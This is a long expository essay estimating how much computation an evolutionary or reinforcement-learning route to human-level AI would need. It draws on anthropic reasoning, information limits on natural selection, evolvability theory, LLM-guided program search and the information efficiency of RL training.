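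Even 10^60 is too low for a real molecular simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for simulating a brain molecule by molecule imply about 10^18 operations per molecule per second, rather than one. But there is little reason to think that evolving intelligence requires simulating molecules accurately. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the best environment would probably be quite unlike nature, and designed to reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. AI programs already learn in very simple worlds, such as board games and symbolic mathematics, and Cotra expects running the environment to take much less computation than running the agent.

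Robots that live in the real world would not need a simulated environment. But a robot cannot grow up a billion times faster than an animal, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating the important steps of evolution this way might take millions of years.

### An estimate from sunlight

Another researcher, Ege Erdil, started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, instead of counting neurons. Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy needed to erase a bit, converts this into a maximum amount of computation. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, the limit is 10^47 bit erasures a year.

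Erdil then reduced this estimate for several reasons. One FLOP probably corresponds to 100 to 1,000 erased bits, and real physical systems are 10^4 to 10^5 times less efficient than the limit. Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy goes into anything relevant to evolution. The Earth's surface is also about 100 times warmer than 3 kelvin, so each erasure takes 100 times more energy. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The billion-year total ranges from 10^43 with the largest reductions to 10^46 with the smallest.

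Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter upper bound. They argue that the average joule of sunlight produces less computation than a joule used by a human being, since much of the sunlight is reflected or just warms the air. Converting the sunlight's energy into computation at human efficiency should therefore give an upper bound. They get an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP and a best guess of 9 × 10^37 if they count only the brain's energy consumption, and about 2 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^37 if they count all the food a person eats. Both upper bounds are slightly below Cotra's 10^41.

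These numbers must depend on more than the human brain's energy efficiency. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Earth receives 4 × 10^33 joules over a billion years, which at that efficiency would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound is about three million times lower. It can only be right if a very small share of the energy went into processing information, or if brains perform far fewer operations than Carlsmith's central estimate.

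Ahuja and Schmidt published their estimate as a draft after two months of part-time work, and they acknowledge its weaknesses. They call the conversion from energy to FLOP unintuitive and possibly "fundamentally flawed", because it is unclear which natural processes count as computation. The energy that powered evolution on Earth might also not be enough to power a simulation of it.

### Every observer finds that evolution succeeded

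All these totals describe one history on one planet, where evolution succeeded in producing intelligent life. Most planets with life may eventually produce something as intelligent as people, or only one in 10^1000 may, an extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom consider. Either way, only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to look back on it, which is an observation selection effect.

If one complete re-run succeeds with probability p, engineers will need 1/p re-runs on average, and the expected computation is 10^41/p FLOP. This is 10^42 FLOP if p is one in ten, but 10^1041 FLOP if p is one in 10^1000, which is more than any computer that could fit into the visible universe could perform. Erdil raised this worry about the sunlight estimate in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*.

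Whether our own existence is evidence about p depends on a philosophical dispute. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them, who knows all this, discovers that they are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely should they think it is that the coin landed heads?

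According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all human beings. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, whereas only 1% are if it landed tails. Discovering that one is in the first ten rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, and the probability of heads is 100/101.

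Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), people should also take their own existence as evidence that there are many observers. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so the person should favour tails by 100 to 1 before looking at the room number. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two cancel out and the probability of heads is one half.

The two assumptions give very different answers about evolution. Under SSA, if the reference class is all intelligent beings that evolved, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about p, because every member of the class finds that evolution succeeded on their planet, whether p is large or tiny. Under SIA, the same fact is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because if it does, there should be about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as in the extreme case. Even if all the biological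 evidence favoured the extreme case by a trillion trillion to one, SIA would still favour easy evolution by 10^976 to 1.

That is also a reason to distrust SIA, since it lets a person settle a question in biology with almost no biological evidence. A stranger consequence is that anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves has to become certain of it.

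SIA does not imply that p is close to one, either. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet where it took 4.5 billion years. Most observers like us may also live in computer simulations run by advanced civilisations. Once such civilisations are common enough to control most computing resources, making evolution easier adds few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than one success per solar system. So even under SIA, the assumption most favourable to the 10^41 figure, the computation required could be much larger.

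### How lucky was the Earth?

Any observer is bound to find that its own ancestors evolved intelligence, so people who reject SIA need other evidence, such as intelligence in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants, whose lineages separated from ours about 300 and 100 million years ago, are also very clever. Evolving a fairly complex brain from a simple nervous system therefore probably doesn't require extraordinary luck.

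This evidence doesn't rule out luck that all these lineages shared, either before or after they separated. Nervous systems evolved before the separation, so any luck in producing neurons is common to all of them. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure genetic feature that later made large brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use a family of proteins that their common ancestor already had. Some of the luck could be more recent. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs made room for clever animals on land, crows and elephants benefited from it as much as we did.

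No species other than humans has reached human-level intelligence. The last stretch may be very hard, or the first species to complete it may prevent others from following, as humans may have done by driving their closest relatives to extinction. The brains of octopuses and crows might also work in ways that cannot be extended to human-level thought, just as chess programs cannot be extended to other tasks.

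The physicist Brandon Carter noted in 1983 that intelligence took about as long to appear as the Earth will remain habitable, to within a small factor. There is no biological reason to expect the two periods to be similar, so the typical time needed for intelligence is probably either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter therefore inferred that it is much longer, and that most planets like the Earth never produce intelligence.

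The economist Robin Hanson developed this into an estimate of how many hard steps evolution had to complete, where a hard step is one that would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. So among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the fraction that succeed by time t is (t/T)^n.

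Suppose the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. If intelligence takes n hard steps to evolve, then among similar planets where it evolves in time, the fraction where it evolves as early as it did here is 0.8^n. For seven hard steps, this is 21%, as Hanson calculated. For a hundred, it is about 2 × 10^−10. Evolution on Earth therefore probably did not depend on hundreds of hard steps.

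But the argument limits the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and whom we hear about only if they succeed. In the successful cases, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years take about the same time to open, because both have to be opened within the hour. The fossil record is therefore consistent with a step of unlimited difficulty, and p could be arbitrarily small. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball 2025) reports on more recent research suggesting that the supposed hard steps may have been less improbable than Carter thought.

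Erdil estimated the correction using Hanson's model of how civilisations spread through space, which suggests that about one planet in 10^20 produces an expanding civilisation, after about six hard steps. Simulating that many planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to the computation, but one long run is much more useful than many short ones. With six hard steps, making a run k times longer multiplies its chance of success by about k^6, so a run about 2,000 times longer achieves as much as 10^20 separate planets. With only three hard steps, the run would need to be about five million times longer. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the total at up to 10^47 FLOP.

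The shortcut works only if the next evolutionary step remains possible while the simulation runs. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible case where it doesn't, in which the first kind of nervous system to evolve usually has a flaw that prevents human-level intelligence, and then occupies every habitat where a better kind might have arisen. Running such a simulation for longer would not help, and the engineers would have to start again.

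Erdil also gave a reason for making no correction. In Hanson's model the hard steps are spread evenly over the Earth's history, so the last one probably happened about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved within the last 10 million years, none of them was a hard step. But a re-run that starts from the first neurons also has to cover the previous 600 million years, and would have to repeat any hard step in the design of nervous systems.

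### Ceiling or floor?

Billions of brains produce human thought, but we know of only one case in which evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if it had failed, we would not have existed to observe the failure. For 10^41 FLOP to be enough, evolution would have to succeed again with different random mutations. Because of this selection effect, we cannot assume that it would.

Someone would also have to set up the search correctly. Jennifer Lin, another critic whose objections Ahuja and Schmidt review, points out that nobody knows how to specify the range of brain designs that evolution explored. Brains have more complicated wiring than artificial networks and can change their structure during life. With the wrong range of designs, no amount of computation would find a human-level brain. Cotra thinks there is about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than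 the evolution figure, and considers 25% defensible.

One can at least argue for an upper bound, because evolution did a certain amount of work and produced intelligence. There is no similar argument for a lower bound, and the calculation doesn't rule out a search that needs only 10^30 FLOP, or even 10^20. Proving a lower bound would require a theorem about search, such as an information-theoretic limit on how fast selection can improve a population.

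The rarity of evolved intelligence would not set a lower bound on the computation needed to build it either. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, blind mutation and selection are a hopeless way to find it, but engineers may still find it by other means. For example, a carpenter can make wheels and an axle in an afternoon, though no animal has evolved them.

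## What is the least an evolutionary search could get by with?

Theorems about how fast selection can improve a population set a minimum for one kind of evolutionary search. If a search has to collect as much information as the working part of the human genome seems to hold, and gets that information only by letting better candidates reproduce more, it has to test at least tens of millions of candidates. Depending on how long each test takes, that could take from about 10^15 to 10^32 FLOP, far below the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimated for natural history. A search that chooses its mutations intelligently can get by with less, and such searches now exist.

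### The size of the genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemicals, so it takes two bits to record:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or 775 megabytes.

This is an upper bound on the genome's Kolmogorov complexity, but much of the sequence is probably useless. Biologists find the useful part by looking for bases under purifying selection, where changes tend to lower fitness (an organism's expected number of offspring). Peck and Waxman (2025) put the share of such bases at 7% or more in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* If the share is 8%, the useful part is 62 megabytes, or about 5 × 10^8 bits, which is half of Turing's guess for the imitation game.

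Peck and Waxman warn that counting the bases where a change would be harmful can greatly overstate how much information selection has stored. They use a standard model in which a population starts from a random genome and accepts improvements until no single change would help. If the effect of every base depends on every other base, a genome of 5 million bases gets stuck after about 17 improvements. Any single change is then harmful, so the usual count gives 10 million bits, although selection has changed at most about one base in 300,000. A list of the 17 changes would take about 400 bits. Real genomes lie between this extreme and the opposite one, in which every base contributes separately and the count is about right.

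### Is the brain's design in the genome?

In 2010 the futurist Ray Kurzweil used the genome to argue that simulating a brain might take only about a million lines of code. He started from the genome's 800 megabytes, reduced this to 50 by compression, and assigned half of that to the brain. The biologist PZ Myers called the premise "utterly false" in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, writing that "the genome is not the program; it's the data." A brain develops through interactions among billions of cells, and the genome supplies only some of the ingredients. Myers gives the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Its effects depend on several other proteins and on the state of the cell, so biologists had to learn what it does by experiment.

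Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its genome. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers objected that the information in a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it. For example, you can't work out the size of the operating systems and games that run on a processor by counting its transistors.

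The processor example works because programmers add the games from outside. When a process follows fixed rules without outside input, a program containing the rules and the starting state can reproduce everything that follows, however complicated it looks. So the description length of a newborn's brain is at most the combined length of the genome, a simulator for the chemistry that expresses it, and whatever information the egg cell, the womb and chance contribute. Chance probably matters little for this purpose, since identical twins differ in the details of their wiring and both turn out intelligent.

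Nobody knows how long the simulator would have to be. The 62 megabytes are the length of a program that runs on a human egg cell inside a mother, and translating it for an ordinary computer means adding an interpreter, as with LISP and Python. Running that interpreter might also take an enormous amount of computation. Myers is therefore right that the genome does not make the brain easy to simulate, but the brain's design could still have a short description.

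The genome also doesn't contain what a person learns from experience. Thomas Landauer estimated that a person retains about 1.5 × 10^9 bits over a lifetime, three times the information in the functional genome. This omission matters less for AGI, because a machine that could learn like a newborn could get its experience from the world as people do.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a related argument from what he calls the genomic bottleneck. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador thinks these evolved rules explain why many animals can do so much soon after birth. If he is right, an evolutionary search could look for the growth rules and leave the individual connections to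 development and learning.

### One bit per generation

Selection adds information by removing possibilities. If half of a population has blue eyes and half brown, and selection continues until everyone has blue eyes, the population has gained one bit. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that selection can add only about one bit per generation, and the physicist Robert Worden extended the argument to sexual reproduction in 1995. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates the limit as log2(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per couple. The limit is one bit if couples average four offspring, two of whom survive to breed, and three bits if they average sixteen.

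At one bit per generation, 5 × 10^8 bits would take 500 million generations. Worden estimates that only about 100 million have passed since animals first had brains. Single-celled ancestors, which reproduce much faster, may have stored a good part of the total before then. The count of useful bases may also be too high, or the speed limit too low.

Worden assumes that perhaps a tenth of selection acted on the brain, which limits the information in its design to about 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes), a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure. Human brains have been expanding for only about two million years, so on this reasoning at most a few per cent of the design is specifically human, and the rest was already present in other primates.

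### How sex changes the limit

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. In every generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. No descendant can then inherit two good mutations that arose in separate lineages, so one lineage has to displace the other.

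With sex, good bits from both parents can end up in the same child. In a population of random genomes, the number of good bits averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the lower half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 × √G bits. Mating then reshuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so the next generation can make a similar gain. For G = 5 × 10^8, the first step adds about 9,000 good bits. The full search takes on the order of √G generations, or a few tens of thousands, instead of the 500 million needed without sex. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), a review, reports the same difference in rates, with a gain of one unit per generation without sex and the square root of the number of genes with it.

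Worden calls MacKay's model absurd because fitness in real organisms is not a sum. A chain of chemical reactions fails if a single enzyme is missing, and an eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together. In Worden's example, a new sense organ takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, and each stage needs about 130 generations to spread, evolution adds only 0.03 bits per generation.

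The criticism of additive fitness is fair, but the example assumes that the stages must occur in sequence. A sexual population can spread many improvements at once, say to the liver, the immune system and the eyes, and their gains add up as long as they don't depend on one another. The rate for a complex organ probably lies between the two models.

### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Selection also has to protect old information against copying errors. In the 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much it can protect. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10^8 per generation, so a genome with 10^8 meaningful bases picks up about one harmful error per generation. Yudkowsky assumed that removing each error requires one death, and that mammals can sustain the loss of about half their offspring. On these assumptions,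 selection cannot maintain more than about 10^8 bases, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky's simulation contradicted the result, and he added a warning to the essay. Wei Dai, a programmer who rewrote the simulation, found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky explains the mistake in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Even if removing every mutation eventually takes a death, one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals that die tend to carry the most.

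The reasoning resembles MacKay's. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average, random mating makes them differ by about √M, so removing the worse half lowers the average by roughly that much. Copying adds μG new mutations per generation, where μ is the error rate and G the number of meaningful bases. The two balance when √M is about μG. Since M cannot exceed G, the limit is

μG ≤ √G, and therefore G ≤ 1/μ².

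For μ = 10^−8 this allows 10^16 bases, so the whole human genome could be meaningful. The figure is too high for real animals because it assumes that selection always removes exactly the worst half, but the 25-megabyte limit is no longer proven. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments that the original argument can be tested, because it implies that no organism has more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Peck and Waxman's count for humans is 49 megabytes, although that count has the weakness they describe.

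### A proved limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers both kinds of reproduction and does not assume additive fitness. They define information as the difference, in bits, between what evolution produces with selection and what it would produce without it. If selection fixes n bases exactly and leaves the rest to chance, that is 2n bits. For the standard models of population genetics, they show that

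information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. C measures how much fitness varies, and is the average of w × log2(w) over the population, where w is an individual's fitness divided by the mean. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is ½ × 2 × log2(2) = 1 bit.

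A sexual population of 10,000 under this much selection could gain up to 20,000 bits in a generation. The older limits were much stricter because they left out chance, in effect assuming that selection is strong enough to decide every outcome. Very strong selection gains only one bit per unit of C, while weak selection on many genes at once can gain up to N bits per unit. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 maintained 88 bits spread over 1,000 genes, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, with a C of only 0.0012.

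### From bits to FLOP

The proved limit is proportional to the population size, so a large enough population could in principle finish in very few generations. But someone running the search on a computer has to pay for every candidate, and Hledík and colleagues note that in genetic algorithms, which are evolutionary searches in software, N is the number of fitness tests per generation. If a search runs for T generations and has to gain I bits, then with sexual reproduction

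N × T ≥ I / (2C).

The left side is the total number of tests. With I = 5 × 10^8 bits and C = 1, it is at least 2.5 × 10^8, no matter how the search divides the tests into generations. Harsher selection lowers the minimum somewhat. If one candidate in 10,000 were the parent of the whole next generation, C would be about 13 and the minimum about 19 million tests. Turing's limit on what a pupil can learn from rewards and punishments alone has a similar basis.

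The total computation for the search is the number of tests times the FLOP in each. The table uses 2.5 × 10^8 tests and two estimates of computation per second: Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm and Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain.

| Test given to each candidate | FLOP per test | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Worm-sized brain, one hour | 3.6 × 10^7 | 9 × 10^15 |
| Human-sized brain, one second | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
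| Human-sized brain, one day | 8.6 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Human-sized brain, twenty years | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^32 |

The length of the test accounts for most of the range, and no theorem sets a minimum for it. The search can discard a candidate that fails to respond to light within a second, but it needs a long test if candidates have to learn a language before they show any promise.

The number of bits is also uncertain. The functional genome includes instructions for livers and bones, and nobody has shown that a machine needs as much information as a human brain. With Worden's 10 million bits, the minimum falls to 5 million tests. It could fall much further if most of the functional bases are random in origin, as in the extreme case that Peck and Waxman describe. The totals also assume that selection works at the greatest rate the theorem permits, and real populations rarely come close.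 The inequality is a proven lower bound, but the figures in the table are lower bounds only if AGI requires the assumed number of bits and the assumed test.

### What selection cannot find

A search might run enough tests to collect plenty of information in principle and still fail because it never receives a useful hint. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) aims to explain quantitatively which mechanisms can evolve with realistic resources.

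In this theory an organism's behaviour is a function that gives a yes or no response to each situation, described by n bits. An ideal function gives the best response in every situation. An organism's performance is how well its responses agree with the ideal ones, averaged over the situations it meets. In each generation a fast random procedure produces a limited number of mutants, and a limited number of experiences gives an estimate of each one's performance. If any mutants are clearly better than their parent, one of them takes over. Otherwise, one that is about as good as the parent does. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class within a number of generations that grows polynomially with n and with the accuracy required.

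Rules of the form "respond if A and B and C are all true" are evolvable when every situation is equally likely. Mutations add, remove or swap conditions, and a rule that is nearly right does noticeably better than one that is wrong.

Parity functions are not evolvable. For example, suppose a panel has 100 switches, and the right answer is yes if an even number of the switches in some hidden group are on. A candidate that has the correct group except for one switch agrees with the right answer in exactly half of all settings, the same as a coin toss, so its performance gives no sign that it is close. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible groups, and selection has no gradual improvements to guide it towards the right one.

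The proof comes from Michael Kearns's work in learning theory on statistical-query learners, which never see individual examples. Each query returns only an average over many examples. Kearns proved that such learners need an exponential number of queries to learn parity functions. As *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* explains, the feedback in Darwinian selection is also an aggregate over a life's experiences, so a statistical-query learner can imitate any feasible evolutionary process. Vitaly Feldman later showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned using only queries that measure how well the learner's current guesses perform.

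This lower bound is proved without assuming that P ≠ NP. But a learner that sees individual examples can find the hidden group easily, because each example gives one linear equation and solving about 110 of them takes roughly a million steps. Evolution can get around the obstacle by producing an animal that learns from its own experience, since a brain does see individual examples. We don't know whether any part of intelligence resembles a parity function. The fact that intelligence evolved is some evidence that no part does, though the observation selection effect weakens it.

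### Chaitin's evolving programs

Gregory Chaitin has proposed a toy model of evolution whose steps can be counted exactly. The organism is a single program that prints a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is a program that takes the organism as input and returns a new one, and shorter mutations are more likely. The new organism replaces the old one if it prints a larger number. The goal is the largest number that any program of N bits can print, which grows faster than any computable function of N.

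Exhaustive search, which uses nothing from earlier attempts, needs about 2^N mutations to reach the goal. An ideal designer who always picks the best mutation needs about N. Cumulative evolution, which tries mutations at random but keeps every improvement, needs between N² and N³. For N = 1,000, that is about 10^301 mutations for exhaustive search, a thousand for the designer, and between a million and a billion for evolution. Evolution is faster than exhaustive search because it can find the answer piece by piece.

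The counts do not translate into FLOP, because mutated programs may run forever and the model relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that recognises such programs at once, which no computer can do. A mutation in the model can also rewrite the whole organism in one step, far more than a copying error in DNA usually changes.

### Mutations that are not blind

By 2018, after decades of attempts to evolve software, nobody had used blind mutation and selection to produce from scratch a program that would take an experienced programmer an hour to write. One system took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and about six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". Sceptics concluded from such results that evolutionary search required too much computation. A random change to a working program usually breaks it, so most mutants provide almost no information about which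 changes would improve it.

Language models have changed this by proposing better mutations. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a person supplies a starting program and a way to score the results. The system shows a language model some of the best programs and their scores, and the model suggests changes to the code. The system then runs and scores each new program and stores the promising ones for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. AlphaEvolve typically needed thousands of proposals, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with a weaker language model, needed millions.

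This is consistent with the theorem of Hledík and colleagues, which counts only what selection adds to the output of unselected mutation. With C = 1, five thousand tests could add at most 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of text. A language model's proposals already contain most of what a working program requires, such as correct syntax and standard techniques, so selection needs to add much less. Valiant's limits also do not apply if the model is given individual failures. It could write a program that solves the equations from a few hundred settings of the switches with the right answers.

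The total also has to include the resources used to create the language model, though. Its developers trained it on a vast amount of code and text written by people, so the information that selection no longer has to supply came from that training, itself a search by another method, and from the work of human programmers.

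## How much experience and computation would reinforcement learning need?

Learning extracts far more information from an animal's life than natural selection does, because selection depends only on how many offspring the animal leaves. Reinforcement learning is an attempt to build machines that learn from experience in a similar way. How much experience they need depends mainly on how soon a reward follows the actions that earned it and how much they already know. An agent that starts with no knowledge and gets a reward only at the end of a long task may need more attempts than any computer could run, but a language model already trained on human text can improve noticeably after a few thousand. The best-known estimate for this route is 10^24 FLOP for the learning in one human life, but it assumes a starting point that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce.

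### A lock with twenty digits

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard formal setting. At each step an agent observes its state, chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and arrives in a new state, which may depend partly on chance. After H steps the episode ends and the agent starts again. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Researchers usually measure how much experience the agent needs by the number of episodes it takes to find a policy that earns close to the highest possible total reward.

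Suppose the agent faces a lock with 10 buttons, which opens after the right sequence of 20 presses and gives no sign of progress before that. There are 10^20 sequences, and a wrong attempt rules out only one of them. Whatever its method, the agent needs 10^20 attempts in the worst case and about half as many on average. At a million attempts a second, the worst case takes about three million years.

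If the lock clicked after every correct press, the agent could find the digits one at a time, and 200 attempts would be plenty. Only the timing of the feedback differs between the two cases. Forecasters call the wait for a useful signal the horizon length.

### Lower bounds for small worlds

Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first lower bound for episodes of a fixed length. Among the problems with S states and A actions, there are some for which every method needs on the order of

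S × A × H² / ε² × ln(1/δ)

episodes to find, with probability 1 − δ, a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best.

Such proofs use hard problems in which, from almost every state, the agent has an even chance of ending up in a good state, which gives a point at every remaining step, or a bad one, which gives none. One action in one state slightly improves the odds. To gain the agent ε points out of about H, that action has to raise the probability of the good state by about ε/H. Detecting a bias that small takes about (H/ε)² trials, just as it takes many tosses to detect a slightly loaded coin. The agent has to run these trials for every combination of state and action, which gives the formula.

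For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, a tolerance of one point and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 10 × 4 × 400 × 3 = 48,000 episodes. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved a higher minimum, with H³ instead of H², for problems whose rules can change from step to step, because the agent also has to find the right moment to act. In the example, that makes 960,000 episodes. Both numbers are rough, since the theorems leave out a constant factor. The number of episodes an existing algorithm needs grows at the same rate as the higher minimum, so researchers have both a lower and an upper bound for problems of this kind.

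The lock fits the same pattern. If the agent sees only which buttons it has pressed so far, each sequence of up to 19 presses is a separate state. That makes about 1.1 × 10^19 states, each with 10 actions.

Richer worlds have too many states to list. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 forms, or about 10^3010, and for an agent that sees such pictures the formula gives a number of episodes with more than 3,000 digits. The theorem still holds, because some conceivable worlds with that many states are that hard, but in them an agent learns nothing about one picture from experience with another. In the real world, two pictures of a kitchen that differ in a few pixels nearly always call for the same action. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) note in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the deep Q-network, a well-known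 game-playing program, needed millions of samples to learn certain Atari video games. That is a lot for a simple game, but far fewer than 10^3010.

### Why good features are not enough

An agent can handle an unlimited number of states by describing each one with a short list of numbers, called features, such as the positions of objects in an image. Du and colleagues studied whether good features make learning fast, assuming that a weighted sum of d features predicts, with a small error, the remaining reward after any action under any policy. If a teacher supplied the right answers, a learner with such features would need only a modest number of examples. But in reinforcement learning, some problems still take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, the number of steps in an episode, once the error is on the order of √(H/d), with the highest total reward scaled to 1.

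In the proof, as in the lock, one reward lies at the end of a long series of choices. Two choices at each of H steps lead to 2^H end points. A space with many dimensions can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each end point can have its own features that hardly overlap with the others'. A weighted sum of the features can then single out the rewarded end point to within the permitted error, but visiting any other end point tells the agent almost nothing about where the reward is. With d = 10,000 features and H = 100 steps, √(H/d) is 0.1 and there are about 10^30 end points.

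Even if the agent knows in advance where every action leads, not knowing the reward's location is enough to make the problem exponentially hard. The problem is also exponentially hard when a weighted sum of the features identifies the best action in every state.

Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári later showed that learning becomes feasible if the errors are small enough and the agent can restart from any state, so Du and colleagues' threshold is roughly right. In 2021 Yuanhao Wang, Ruosong Wang and Sham Kakade proved that an agent can need exponentially many episodes even if the features predict the best policy's rewards exactly.

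Du and colleagues argue that almost any choice of features gives rise to a hard problem like theirs. But their construction also puts the reward in an arbitrary place, and nobody has shown that becoming generally intelligent involves finding anything so well hidden. They prove, too, that reinforcement learning can need exponentially more experience than imitation. One demonstration by somebody who knows the combination replaces 10^20 attempts at the lock, and human writing contains many demonstrations.

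### One bit per episode

A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. An agent that has to learn N bits from such rewards alone therefore needs at least N episodes. Turing's limit on teaching by rewards and punishments follows from the same reasoning and holds for every learning method. Legg's theorem for reinforcement learners, by contrast, limits how short the finished agent can be, however much experience it had.

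Most episodes carry much less than one bit. If the agent passes with probability p, the result carries on average

p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)) bits.

An episode's success or failure carries one bit of information when the probability of success, p, is one half, 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and 0.00002 bits when p is one in a million. The lock's combination is about 66 bits long, so at one bit per episode, learning it would take at least 67 attempts. But a random attempt succeeds with probability 10^−20 and carries only about 7 × 10^−19 bits, which brings the estimate back to roughly 10^20 attempts. Programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves avoid this problem, because an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half.

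Predicting text provides information much faster than reinforcement learning does. In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text and then sees the right one. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a token provides at most 16 bits at the start, when the model has no idea which of about 100,000 tokens comes next, and about 3 bits for most of the training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets its one bit, or a million if the task would take a person an hour or two. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning makes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information available per unit of computation than pre-training.

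*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article by John Schulman and colleagues, gives a figure of 5.3 million episodes for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model. At one bit per episode or less, the rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. This stage took 100,000 GPU-hours, which was 3.75% of the computation for pre-training (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, 2025), so the rewards supplied at most 53 bits per GPU-hour. DeepSeek had pre-trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.7 million GPU-hours. At 3 bits per token, pre-training supplied about 17 million bits per GPU-hour, roughly 300,000 times as many.

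Schulman and colleagues also tested the argument using LoRA, a method that leaves a model's own parameters (its adjustable numbers) unchanged and trains a small add-on. They gave a model with 8 billion parameters about 10,000 mathematics problems and let it try each one 32 times. The rewards could carry at most 320,000 bits, so an add-on with 3 million parameters should have had ample room for what the model learned. Training the add-on worked as well as retraining all 8 billion parameters. Using *TinyLoRA*, researchers at Meta brought a model with 7 billion parameters to 91% on a test of school mathematics by training only 13 parameters.

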